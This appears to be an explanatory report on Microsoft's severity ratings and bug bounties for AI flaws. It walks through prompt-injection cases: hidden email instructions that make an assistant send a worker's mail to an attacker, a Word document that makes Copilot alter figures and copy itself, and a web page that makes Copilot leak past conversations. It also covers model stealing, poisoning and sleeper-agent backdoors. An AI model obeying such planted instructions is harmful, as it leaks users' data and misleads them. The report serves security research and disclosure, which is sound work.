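An attacker can manipulate a model's response by prompt injection or by input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. Microsoft rates both in the same way. MSRC checks whether the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If so, the rating depends on whether the attack requires a user to do anything.

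| What the attacker can do | No user interaction | One or more clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data | Critical | Important |
| Perform privileged actions on another user's behalf | Critical | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Content-related issue | Content-related issue |

Suppose an attacker sends an office worker an email containing hidden instructions, and the worker's AI assistant reads it while answering an unrelated question. The instructions make the assistant collect the worker's other emails and send them to the attacker. If this happens without the worker clicking anything, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical. If the assistant displays a link, and the emails reach the attacker only when the worker clicks on it, the rating is Important. If the instructions only make the assistant give a false summary of an email, Microsoft calls the result a content-related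 issue, its term for harmful or misleading output, which it sorts separately without a severity rating.

The table has no Moderate or Low entries, so a prompt injection is either serious enough for Microsoft to prioritise a fix or not a security vulnerability. In practice, some may fall in between, because MSRC also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* page, which lists rewards for reporting flaws in the Copilot assistant, includes an award for inference manipulation rated Moderate.

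The type of data doesn't affect the rating here, unlike in the bug bar for online services. A vulnerability that lets an attacker steal a worker's lunch order without a click is rated Critical, as is one that exposes the company's payroll. This rule is easy to apply, and it makes some sense for an assistant that can read a whole mailbox, because the attacker can usually choose what to ask for.

In the AI classification, a vulnerability that would otherwise be rated Critical is rated Important if exploiting it requires even a single click from the user. Clicks matter less for Windows, where clicking a link in an email counts as normal use.

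It is less clear whether using the assistant counts as interaction. The worker in the example had to ask a question before the assistant read the malicious email. If MSRC counted that, hardly any indirect injection against a chat assistant could be Critical, so "interaction" presumably means some action beyond normal use. Even on that reading, MSRC doesn't always seem to follow the rule. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft rated one set of Copilot flaws Critical, but *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack that needs a click, which should make it Important.

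The requirement that an attack harm another user excludes most of what people do to chatbots in their own sessions. Someone who gets a strange answer by typing an injection into their own chat affects nobody else. Microsoft said in 2023 that such cases were out of scope, but encouraged researchers to report them to the product team like any other non-security bug. This is reasonable from a security point of view, since the person gains no access beyond what their account already has. But the rule also excludes victims who don't use the product, such as someone who receives a scam letter written with a jailbroken assistant's help.

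### When the attacker only changes the answer

A false summary can do as much damage as a stolen email. For example, the hidden instructions could make the assistant give the attacker's bank account number when the worker asks where to pay an invoice, and the worker could then send the money there. The published table would class this as a content-related issue, because the assistant has sent no data to the attacker and has not used any of the worker's privileges.

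In August 2023, Microsoft's classification treated a manipulated response as a more severe vulnerability if a product showed it directly to other users or used it to make decisions affecting them. Under either condition, the harm could come from a wrong answer. By November 2024, the classification required data theft or privileged actions instead. This is probably the most important change to the rules for manipulated responses, although the change of name from "command injection" to "prompt injection" is easier to notice.

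Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained why it narrowed the rule. One practical advantage is that investigators can check whether data left a mailbox. False summaries are harder to assess because language models also produce them without any attacker, so MSRC would have to establish that the injection caused the error and then judge how much it matters to the reader.

Some attacks combine a content-related issue with an action on the victim's behalf. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot quietly alter a report's figures and copy the instructions into the finished file, which can then infect the next document. Changing the figures looks like a content-related issue. Copying the instructions looks more like an action on the victim's behalf, but it's debatable whether that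 action is "privileged", since Copilot was supposed to write the file anyway. Microsoft issued two fixes, and neither closed the underlying flaw.

### Inferred information

When an attacker infers information from a model, the rating depends on what the attacker learns and which of Microsoft's four data classes it belongs to. The classes come from the online services bug bar and range from Highly Confidential down to Public. For any given kind of information, the two highest classes receive the same rating.

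| Vulnerability | What the attacker works out | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether particular records were in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Unknown details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | The contents of individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
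| Property inference | Sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | What other users have typed or submitted | Important | Low | Low |
| System prompt extraction | The instructions that the operator gave the model | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

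None of these ratings applies unless the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy". Microsoft gives no figure for that level, and an attack that sounds accurate may reveal very little. Suppose a hospital with 100,000 patients trains a model on the records of 1,000 of them. An attack correctly identifies 90 percent of those 1,000 but also wrongly picks out 5 percent of the other patients. It names 900 people who were in the training data and 4,950 who weren't, so only about 15 percent of the names are right. If it wrongly picked out only 0.01 percent of the others, about 10 names would be wrong and about 99 percent would be right. MSRC could reasonably dismiss the less accurate attack and accept the more accurate one, but a researcher doesn't know where the threshold lies between them.

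Microsoft rates membership inference against medical records as Moderate if the attack is accurate enough and the records are confidential. This treats the attack more seriously than in 2019, when Marshall and colleagues considered it a matter for Microsoft's privacy staff. However, MSRC normally closes Moderate reports without a fix, so the person whose record was in the training data may be no better off.

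The distinction between inferring membership and inferring attributes can also be artificial, since both can reveal the same fact about a patient. If the training data covers a single disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis, but the rating is only Moderate. Inferring which disease a patient has from a model trained on many diseases is rated Important.

Microsoft also rates a data leak as less severe when it happens through a model. In its online services bug bar, Microsoft rates a missing access check that exposes another customer's sensitive data as Critical. It rates reconstructing the same data from a model's answers as only Important. If the lower rating reflects possible errors in the reconstruction, it counts that uncertainty twice, because MSRC rates the flaw only when the attacker is sufficiently accurate.

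### Why a copied model outranks a reconstructed record

Microsoft rates extracting confidential model weights as Critical and reconstructing confidential training records as Important. If a hospital's model and the patient records it was trained on are both confidential, a vulnerability that lets an attacker copy the model is rated higher than one that lets an attacker recover a patient's file. In the next confidentiality class down, copying a model is Important and reconstructing a record is Moderate.

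Microsoft gives no reason for this order. One possible justification is that a stolen copy helps an attacker develop other attacks. As Marshall and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the attacker can do this entirely offline, where the owner can't see the attempts. If MSRC rated model stealing by the worst outcome it could lead to, as it does with minor flaws in Windows, the rating could be Critical. But this would justify a Critical rating only for models whose misuse has Critical consequences. The classification doesn't make this distinction, so stealing a confidential model that recommends films would also be rated Critical.

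The data classes suggest another explanation, since they put harm to the business and its customers first. A company that has spent a great deal on training a model has a lot to lose if a competitor copies it, while a patient whose record leaks is at most a customer of Microsoft's customer. The rating for model stealing is also an exception to the idea that an attacker must harm another user, because the direct victim is the model's owner.

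Under the ratings in Marshall and colleagues' 2019 guide, copying BigML's credit model would probably have been Moderate. Under the current rules, copying an equivalent Microsoft model would be Critical, the highest rating, if the company classed the model's weights as Confidential, even though the attack uses only permitted queries in both cases.

### Changes between 2023 and 2026

| Subject | August 2023 | November 2024 | June 2026 |
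|---|---|---|---|
| Name for malicious instructions in a model's input | Command injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| False answer shown to another user | Vulnerability | Content-related issue | Content-related issue |
| Data and model poisoning | Vulnerability | Vulnerability | No category |
| System prompt extraction | Among the vulnerability types | Not in scope | Expressly not a vulnerability |

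Microsoft said it chose the term "command injection" in 2023 partly to make clear that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. An instruction that made the model perform a completely different task would count, but irrelevant information wouldn't. Microsoft also wanted a term that covered images and other inputs as well as text.

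Microsoft has not given a similar explanation for dropping the term "AI command injection". "Prompt injection" was already the usual name, and the later definition makes the same point by requiring "a specific security impact". The old name was still in use in March 2026, when the advisory *CVE-2026-26133 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* described the flaw as "AI command injection", so a search of Microsoft's advisories for prompt injection needs to include both terms.

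Microsoft does not appear to have changed the classification again since June 2026. In May, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its bug bar for the time being, even though people were finding vulnerabilities faster. The Copilot bounty page, which Microsoft last revised on 20 October 2026, still has inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure as its AI-specific categories.

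### System prompts

A system prompt is the instructions that an operator gives a model before a user's conversation begins. It might tell a customer-service bot to be polite, discuss only the company's products and not reveal these instructions. Users have been extracting system prompts since the first chatbots built on language models, often just with cleverly worded requests.

At first, Microsoft wanted reports of prompt extraction. The 2023 announcement included it among the new types of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. That October, the company began paying for reports of flaws in Bing's AI features. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities in the new AI-powered Bing experiences* lists "revealing Bing's internal workings and prompts" among the eligible results.

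By November 2024, the classification marked prompt extraction "Not in scope" for every class of data, and the current text states that such extraction is not a vulnerability. The Copilot bounty page also excludes attempts to leak all or part of the system prompt.

Microsoft applied this rule to four problems that the security engineer John Russell reported in Copilot, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*. They included prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, and a way to get forbidden file types past the upload filter by encoding them as text. Microsoft decided that none was a vulnerability. It said that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data or additional privileges.

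OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives a better argument for the exclusion than Microsoft does in its own statements. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP considers a leaked system prompt harmless in itself, because an attacker can work out many of the rules anyway by watching how the model responds. A leak is dangerous if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the operator relies on it to enforce security. The operator makes a mistake by putting a password in the prompt, or by relying on an instruction such as "only show salaries to managers" when no other check protects the salaries.

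Russell objected that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, refused inputs that Copilot accepted. This suggests that Microsoft could block more of them, but it doesn't show that accepting them harms anyone.

A more serious problem is that the exclusion has no exception for prompts containing confidential information, which is the case OWASP worries about. If an attacker used a password from a leaked prompt to reach other people's data, MSRC could still rate the consequences under another heading, such as improper access control. But the researcher would have to demonstrate that attack, because MSRC does not rate the leak alone.

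### The removal of poisoning

The 2023 rules treated tampering with a model's training data, architecture, training code or settings as model poisoning. Microsoft required proof that the tampering had affected the finished model. A researcher who had inserted a backdoor, for example, needed to show that it survived training and that specific inputs could trigger it.

In the November 2024 text, Microsoft rated poisoning Critical if the model made decisions about other users or generated content that they would see directly, and Low if only the attacker would see the results. Microsoft's original announcement had said that attacks affecting only the attacker were out of scope, so the later text was slightly broader.

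On 16 September 2025, Microsoft removed model manipulation from the awards on its Copilot bounty page "to align with" the AI severity classification. The classification must therefore have dropped the category by that date, about two years after it was published. Microsoft gave no other reason in its note, even though Marshall and colleagues had called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning in 2019.

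One possible reason is that the ordinary bug bars already cover many cases. An attacker who breaks into a server to change training data has exploited an ordinary flaw, and MSRC can rate that flaw without knowledge of machine learning. Outsiders may also have found it hard to submit an acceptable report. To prove that a backdoor survived training, a researcher would normally have to poison a real Microsoft model and wait for the company to train it, which could affect other customers.

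The ordinary bug bars don't help when the attacker has permission to contribute data. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay only talked to it, and someone who publishes misleading web pages for a company to collect as training data hasn't broken into anything. A separate category was most useful for these cases. MSRC can still rate such a report at its own discretion, but researchers can no longer look up the likely rating.

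Microsoft is still concerned about corrupted models. Its paper *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable AI agent into a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden malicious behaviour, by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It also reports that advanced AI agents could detect the suspicious edits. Removing poisoning from the classification doesn't directly affect this kind of attack, because the classification always treated changes to a finished model's weights as tampering. But a poisoned dataset can also produce a model with a backdoor, and poisoning no longer has its own published rating.

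### The altered stop sign under both schemes

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues gave the highest severity rating to any attack that could control a model's answer, whatever the model was used for. Under the current rules, causing a photo album to label a dog as a cat does not count as a security vulnerability.

The severity rating is less satisfactory for a driverless car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone coloured light on the sign. Marshall and colleagues rated this attack Critical without considering whether anyone was in the car or another vehicle was coming.

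Under Microsoft's August 2023 rules, the attack would be an input perturbation. Microsoft required a clear change to a valid input that consistently produced wrong outputs and had a demonstrable security impact. An attack that worked only at dusk and from one angle might have failed that test. A reliable attack would have had a higher severity, because the car would be using the manipulated output to make a decision that affected its passenger.

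The current text is harder to apply. The attacker takes no data, so the rating depends on whether the car has performed "privileged actions on behalf of another user". Arguably it has, because the car drives on the passenger's behalf and no outsider should be able to influence its brakes. If so, the flaw would be Critical, because the passenger doesn't have to click anything.

But the phrase more naturally refers to permissions on a computer system, such as the authority to send email from someone's account. The car was always allowed to cross the junction, and it did so because it had the wrong information. On this interpretation the attacker has only influenced the model's output, so a possibly fatal crash is a content-related issue and gets no severity rating. Under either interpretation, the people in the crossing traffic don't count, because they aren't users of the car.

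Microsoft's own example of input perturbation has the same difficulty. In it, an attacker alters an image so that a model misclassifies it. If the misclassification has no further consequences, the attack only influences the output and would not receive a security rating.

Microsoft wrote the rules for its own products, probably with assistants like Copilot in mind rather than cars. Looking at consequences is also sensible in principle, because fooling an image classifier doesn't always change what the car does. The car's cameras capture a sign many times as it approaches, and its map may show that it has to stop. The weakness is that the table covers only two kinds of consequence, and neither is physical injury. This could matter in practice, because the bug bar supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) still includes the stop sign and now refers readers to the AI classification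 for its severity.

### Predictable triage and a common language

Microsoft mainly argues that publishing the rules helps researchers and its own engineers understand each other. Microsoft (2023) said that its online services bug bar would provide "a common language" for discussing the impact of a flaw, and it described the AI classification in similar terms four months later. It also hoped that researchers would concentrate on the areas with the highest impact. *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (Microsoft, 2025) extended the approach by applying the online services bug bar to Copilot, so that ordinary web flaws in the product also had published ratings.

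Other AI vendors often give researchers much less guidance. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that of 264 companies, 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Someone who finds a prompt injection in a Microsoft product can at least run the attack in advance to check whether it reaches another user's data and whether it needs a click, and MSRC can check both the same way.

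Microsoft's published rules made it fairly easy to see why it had rejected the reports, but Russell wasn't persuaded that the rules were right. That may be good enough for Microsoft, since a triage team needs to make consistent decisions even when people disagree with them.

The classification is harder to apply consistently where its categories overlap. Suppose an attacker uses a crafted prompt to make a chatbot reveal a confidential message that another user typed. This is almost exactly Microsoft's example of input extraction, which it rates Important. It is also a prompt injection that takes another user's data without any action by the victim, which Microsoft rates Critical. Microsoft doesn't specify which entry takes precedence. MSRC might choose the higher rating, as it does when someone combines flaws in Windows, but two careful readers could easily disagree about which rating applies.

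Microsoft can also depart from the table. It describes the ratings as guidelines, considers ease of exploitation without saying how much weight it gets, and reserves the right to change the classifications at any time. Some flexibility is unavoidable when new attacks appear every few months, but it makes the published ratings less useful for planning research. For example, Microsoft rated data poisoning Critical in early 2025, but the category no longer existed by the middle of September.

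## Harmful content, which is sorted but not rated

MSRC's rules for AI systems now have a second half, which covers content-related issues. Microsoft sorts these issues into 11 categories, from chemical and biological weapons to fairness, but gives none of the categories a severity rating. MSRC decides whether each reported issue is in scope, meaning that staff will investigate it.

In November 2024 the rules mentioned content-related issues only to note that Microsoft assessed them separately, under its responsible AI principles. Microsoft had probably added the categories by 16 September 2025, when it revised the list of exclusions on its Copilot bounty page. By early December that list used a longer title for the rules, "Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems". The title probably dates from the September revision, because the only revisions in between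 concerned which products the programme covered.

### The scope test

MSRC decides whether an issue is in scope by considering the depth of the response, whether the information is publicly available, the nature of the interaction, and whether the AI system is a finished product or an experiment. These factors apply differently across the categories. In one hypothetical report, Copilot explains how nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. In another, a recruiter asks Copilot to rank 20 job applicants, and one drops several places when the name on the CV changes from a man's to a woman's.

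| Factor | Explanation of nerve agents | Ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the response | Shallow: a general mechanism, with no instructions | Hard to apply, because a ranking contains almost no detail |
| Public availability | In any pharmacology textbook | Doesn't apply, because nobody could look the ranking up |
| Nature of the interaction | A direct question | An ordinary request at work |
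| Product or experiment | Finished product | Finished product |

The first report is presumably out of scope. It might have been in scope if Copilot had given quantities, equipment and a step that published sources leave out. But public availability is a less reliable guide than it seems, because an answer that draws on forty scattered papers could save somebody months of work even if it contains nothing secret.

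The second report ought to be in scope, but only because of the last two factors. The first two seem designed for dangerous knowledge, which does more harm the more detailed it is, so they don't fit a biased ranking, which does its harm with just a list of names.

One screenshot is enough to show that a system gave a textbook answer about weapons, but the recruiter also has to show that the drop wasn't chance. If they test 50 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, the woman might rank lower in 30 of them. An unbiased system that ranked each pair by coin toss would still put her lower at least 30 times in about one such test in ten. If she ranks lower in 120 of 200 pairs, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce a result that extreme only about three times in a thousand.

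### Reporting "AI derived harm"

Users report either case through the MSRC Researcher Portal by selecting "AI derived harm" under "Security Impact", an awkward heading for a content issue. Microsoft gave the same instruction for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, during a research event in early 2026. On both pages, the instruction appears in the list of things that earn no bounty, where someone who isn't looking for a reward could easily miss it.

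The next steps are less clear. Microsoft promises to answer vulnerability reports within about one business day, but gives a case number only to those that meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Taken literally, that rule would stop a report about the biased ranking at the first step. Microsoft must have another procedure for such reports, since it invites them and has rules for their scope, but it doesn't seem to have published the stages or any deadlines.

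Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety, one possible sign of how reports turn out, had a single entry in November 2025, dated 31 January of that year. The entry credits David Noever of PeopleTec for "Ai Safety", without describing the problem. The page's introduction thanks people for reporting "security vulnerabilities", so even this entry may not concern harmful content. The short list could mean that MSRC accepts few reports of harmful content, or that nobody updates the page.

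### Why MSRC refuses child sexual abuse material

MSRC does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people elsewhere, probably for legal reasons. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures, treated this material as a matter of strict liability, where a person can commit an offence without intending harm. Possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal, even if the images are synthetic.

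In MSRC's usual process, the researcher sends proof of the bug and staff reproduce it. If the bug is that an image generator produces abuse material, the researcher would be sending illegal images and staff would be making new ones.

The comparison did not include Microsoft. Of the 12 systems, Longpre and colleagues credited only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, with guidance on this material, although Google sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. An explicit refusal is therefore better than what most researchers find, but it may mean that the engineers who could fix the image generator hear about the problem late or not at all.

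### What Microsoft's red team found hard to measure

Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, tests the company's products by imitating attackers and ordinary users. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The team focused on application security at first but has increasingly looked for harmful content. The paper offers eight lessons and five case studies but no count of the failures the team found, so it is better evidence of why these harms are hard to assess than of how common they are.

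One of the case studies concerns an ordinary security flaw. An AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and get the service to send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network. They knew the cause and could check that the attack no longer worked.

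Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a tester who gets a harmful response from a model usually doesn't know how often the same prompt, or a similar one, would produce harm, because the output varies between attempts. The tester also usually doesn't know why the model responded as it did, or what other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the response is harmful, so testers need a detailed policy covering many situations. Traditional vulnerabilities, by contrast, are usually "reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". This slightly overstates how easy traditional vulnerabilities are to assess, since Microsoft and the researcher scored the Teams flaw very differently.

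The team's test for gender bias shows the first and third problems. The testers wrote prompts for an image generator that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The paper reproduces four of the images but gives no totals. If 40 of the 50 bosses had been men, the generator's true rate of male bosses could plausibly have been from about 67 to 89 percent. Fifty attempts are far too few for rarer harms. If a prompt produces something dangerous in 1 percent of attempts, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 attempts would produce nothing dangerous.

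More images would narrow the range, but they wouldn't establish what the right figure is. One person might want half of the bosses to be women, while another might want the generator to match the proportion in real offices. Anyone rating the severity would have to choose one of these targets before measuring how far off the generator was.

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content "probably worse" when a user triggers it by accident than when a user works to get past the safeguards, even if the content is identical. MSRC already reasons similarly about prompt injection, rating an attack that needs no click higher than one that does.

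Some judgements also require specialists. The red team found that a language model can reliably grade another model's output for hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. MSRC usually triages reports in two days, which leaves little time to find a specialist, such as a chemist who can judge the depth of an answer about nerve agents.

Even so, the red team was working towards a kind of severity scale for one of the most subjective harms. In another case study, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. With experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, they were writing guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky responses, and separate the possible harms to the user "by severity". The guidelines were unfinished in January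 2025, but the testers evidently thought such harms could be graded.

### Whether content issues should have ratings

Microsoft has not explained why it doesn't rate content-related issues. The best available explanation is that they are hard to measure. Another may be that Microsoft has promised to prioritize issues rated Important or Critical, and engineers may not know how to fix a biased ranking the way they know how to update FFmpeg.

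Other companies differ on whether harmful content is in scope. In the AI vendors' disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied, harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 of 22 mentions and excluded in the other 12. Hallucination, where a model makes things up, was in scope in only one of seven mentions. When vendors explained why they excluded a type of AI flaw, they most often said that nobody had demonstrated enough impact or that the model was behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, by contrast, gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. Piao and colleagues still count Microsoft among the nine "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports, mostly because it explains its rules so fully.

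Leaving out ratings does avoid false precision. If MSRC rated the biased ranking Moderate, it would appear as serious as a Moderate flaw in Windows, and it's hard to say what that comparison would mean. The update advice that comes with each rating would also be of little use, because a customer usually has nothing to install when a chatbot gives a harmful answer.

MSRC could rate harmful content by describing scenarios, as its bug bars do for software flaws. Such ratings wouldn't need to be precise, since the bug bars never were. Giving anyone who asks complete instructions for making a nerve agent would rank near the top of any sensible scale. MSRC's staff already have to judge how detailed an answer is and whether its information is public to decide if it is in scope, and people who can judge that can often tell which of two answers is worse. Microsoft is also a partner in a draft scale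 that rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker. Fairness is the hardest of the 11 categories to rate, but that is a weak reason to leave them all unrated.

The loss of priority matters because harmful content is common. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, which held 1,130 incidents in December 2024. They linked 320 of these to vendors whose policies mention AI, and found that most real incidents concerned content safety, while the vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The database relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, so it probably overstates the share of visible harms and understates unnoticed data thefts. Still, a security team that ranks its work by severity has no rating for the kind of failure that the public reports most.

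Microsoft could give every content report a case number, a decision on scope and a reason without rating the report from Low to Critical. The argument about precision therefore also doesn't affect whether the person who sent the report gets an answer.

### A proposal to report flaws of every kind

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a system for reporting flaws, whether or not they count as security vulnerabilities. It summarises a paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Microsoft. It notes that AI companies with bug bounties often accept only security flaws, and asks them to consider safety and trustworthiness flaws too.

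Under the proposal, a researcher fills in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. The recruiter could therefore report 120 out of 200 pairs rather than a single screenshot. Companies would let people report anonymously and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, because similar models often share flaws.

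Some of this now exists. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026), whose staff had contributed to the proposal, published a standard legal promise that companies can offer to people who test AI in good faith. CyberScoop reports that the promise covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, described plans for a prototype reporting website and discussions about piloting the coordination centre.

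The website became FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues designed after comparing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Their definition of a flaw resembles the CERT Coordination Center's broad definition of a vulnerability, but it expressly covers safety problems and other undesirable effects. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The recruiter could answer no to the second question and still file a report, which has only six required fields. Anyone who answers yes to the third gets directions to the proper authorities.

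FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. At that stage it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations, although anyone could download a finished report and send it themselves (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It connects to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for coordinating fixes between vendors. The centre's staff can review a report, alert the affected vendors and issue CVE numbers (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). This connection helps most with flaws that already look like security vulnerabilities.

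Longpre and colleagues did not consult Microsoft for FLARE-AI, although its name appears on the original proposal. A recruiter could use the FLARE-AI form to send MSRC a much better report about the biased ranking, but MSRC would still decide by its own test whether to investigate.

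## Bug bounties for AI flaws

Microsoft pays for some reports about its AI products, and the amount depends heavily on the severity rating. It doesn't rate or pay for reports of harmful content.

### From Bing to Copilot

Microsoft's bounty programme for AI flaws began on 12 October 2023, with awards of up to $15,000 for flaws in the AI features of its Bing search engine. Microsoft had already run a challenge for invited researchers and, two months before the launch, had published its AI severity classification. It switched the programme to Copilot in April 2024. On 19 November 2024 it raised the awards, offering up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw in any of the classification's three categories: inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential information disclosure.

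A week later, Microsoft deleted the programme's own list of eligible vulnerabilities and referred researchers to the classification instead, which tied awards closely to the ratings. In September 2025, Microsoft dropped the award for model manipulation when it removed that category from the classification.

In January 2025 Microsoft added new types of flaw to the award table. These appear to be ordinary ones such as code injection, where an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's code. On 6 February Microsoft extended the programme to Moderate flaws, with awards of up to $5,000, saying that they "can have significant implications". eWeek gives the example of a flaw that lets someone work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Microsoft may pay for a report of such a flaw without fixing it, as it normally leaves Moderate flaws in place.

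Awards for attacks on the model itself shrank as the programme grew. By May 2026 the maximum award for inference manipulation in Copilot was $8,000. Microsoft's revision notes don't mention a reduction, but they record changes to the award table in January and May 2025, so the cut was probably made then. The earlier $30,000 may have included a bonus, since it is exactly double the $15,000 maximum at launch. According to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025), a 100 percent bonus on all Copilot awards would continue after that spring's hacking event. The May 2026 terms mention no bonus, and $8,000 is little more than half of what Microsoft offered in 2023.

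### What a prompt injection is worth

These are some of the awards that Microsoft offered for Copilot flaws in May 2026. The amount also depended on whether Microsoft judged the report's quality to be high, medium or low. Microsoft offered no award for flaws with a severity rating of Low.

| Type of flaw | Critical, high-quality report | Critical, low-quality report | Important, high-quality report | Moderate, high-quality report |
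|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site scripting | $8,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

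Suppose a researcher hides instructions on a web page, and when someone asks Copilot to summarise the page, the instructions make it send that person's earlier conversations to the researcher. The researcher would use a second test account as the victim, because Microsoft forbids researchers to access other people's data. This flaw is inference manipulation, and it is rated Critical because it exposes another user's data without a click. A high-quality report would earn $8,000. A low-quality one would earn $2,000, which is less than a high-quality report of a flaw with the lower rating of Important.

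The researcher might also argue that the flaw is information disclosure, which is worth up to $12,000. If MSRC accepted both descriptions, it would pay only the higher award, so the researcher would get $12,000, not $20,000. If the hidden instructions could also make one of Microsoft's servers run the researcher's code, the report might earn $30,000 as code injection. Researchers therefore earn the most when they use prompt injection to reach an ordinary flaw.

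All of these versions could be rated Critical, yet the highest award is almost four times the lowest. One explanation is that a bounty has to attract people with the right skills, and finding a prompt injection usually takes less specialised knowledge than finding a way to run code on a server. If so, the awards partly reflect how hard a flaw is to find, and a low award doesn't mean Microsoft thinks the flaw does little damage.

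That explanation doesn't work for Microsoft's business applications, where the order is reversed. Microsoft has a separate bounty programme for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build AI agents. In November 2026, that programme offered up to $30,000 for a Critical inference manipulation but only $20,000 for a Critical code injection. Microsoft doubles the award if a Critical flaw crosses from one customer's data to another's, so a prompt injection could earn $60,000, the programme's advertised maximum.

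| Programme | Critical inference manipulation | Critical code injection |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, November 2024 | $30,000 | Not in the table |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Copilot, May 2026 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, November 2026 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

Microsoft can pay almost four times as much for a flaw in one product as for a flaw of the same type and rating in another. It may consider a manipulated agent more dangerous when the agent can change a company's sales or payroll records, but Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's email, and the award there was $8,000. Perhaps different parts of Microsoft set their own prices.

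### Complete and incomplete reports

On 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced the three quality levels with two, Complete and Not Complete. In the Dynamics and Power Platform programme, a Not Complete report earns a tenth of the full award, so a researcher who leaves out one required item could get $3,000 instead of $30,000. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, and the result doesn't affect the severity rating.

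A Complete report needs clear steps to reproduce the flaw, a "reliable, minimized proof of concept", the conditions for the attack, its impact and, "to the extent possible", its root cause. Reliability is hard to achieve in attacks on language models. A prompt injection that works three times in ten could be very useful to an attacker who can send a thousand emails, but a Microsoft engineer who tries it twice may see it fail both times. The root cause is also hard to identify, as Microsoft's own red team found with harmful responses, so that qualification should help researchers.

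Microsoft says that complete reports let its engineers assess flaws with less follow-up. Submissions also rose dramatically in the first half of 2026, driven by AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. Over the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports on all its products, or about $7,900 each. That average is about the same as the maximum award for a Critical prompt injection in Copilot.

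### What earns nothing

Microsoft's Copilot terms from May 2026 list several kinds of AI report that typically earn no bounty:

- prompt injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker
- attempts to leak all or part of the system prompt
- cases where the model only pretends to run code
- content-related issues
- flaws in OpenAI's models, which researchers should report to OpenAI
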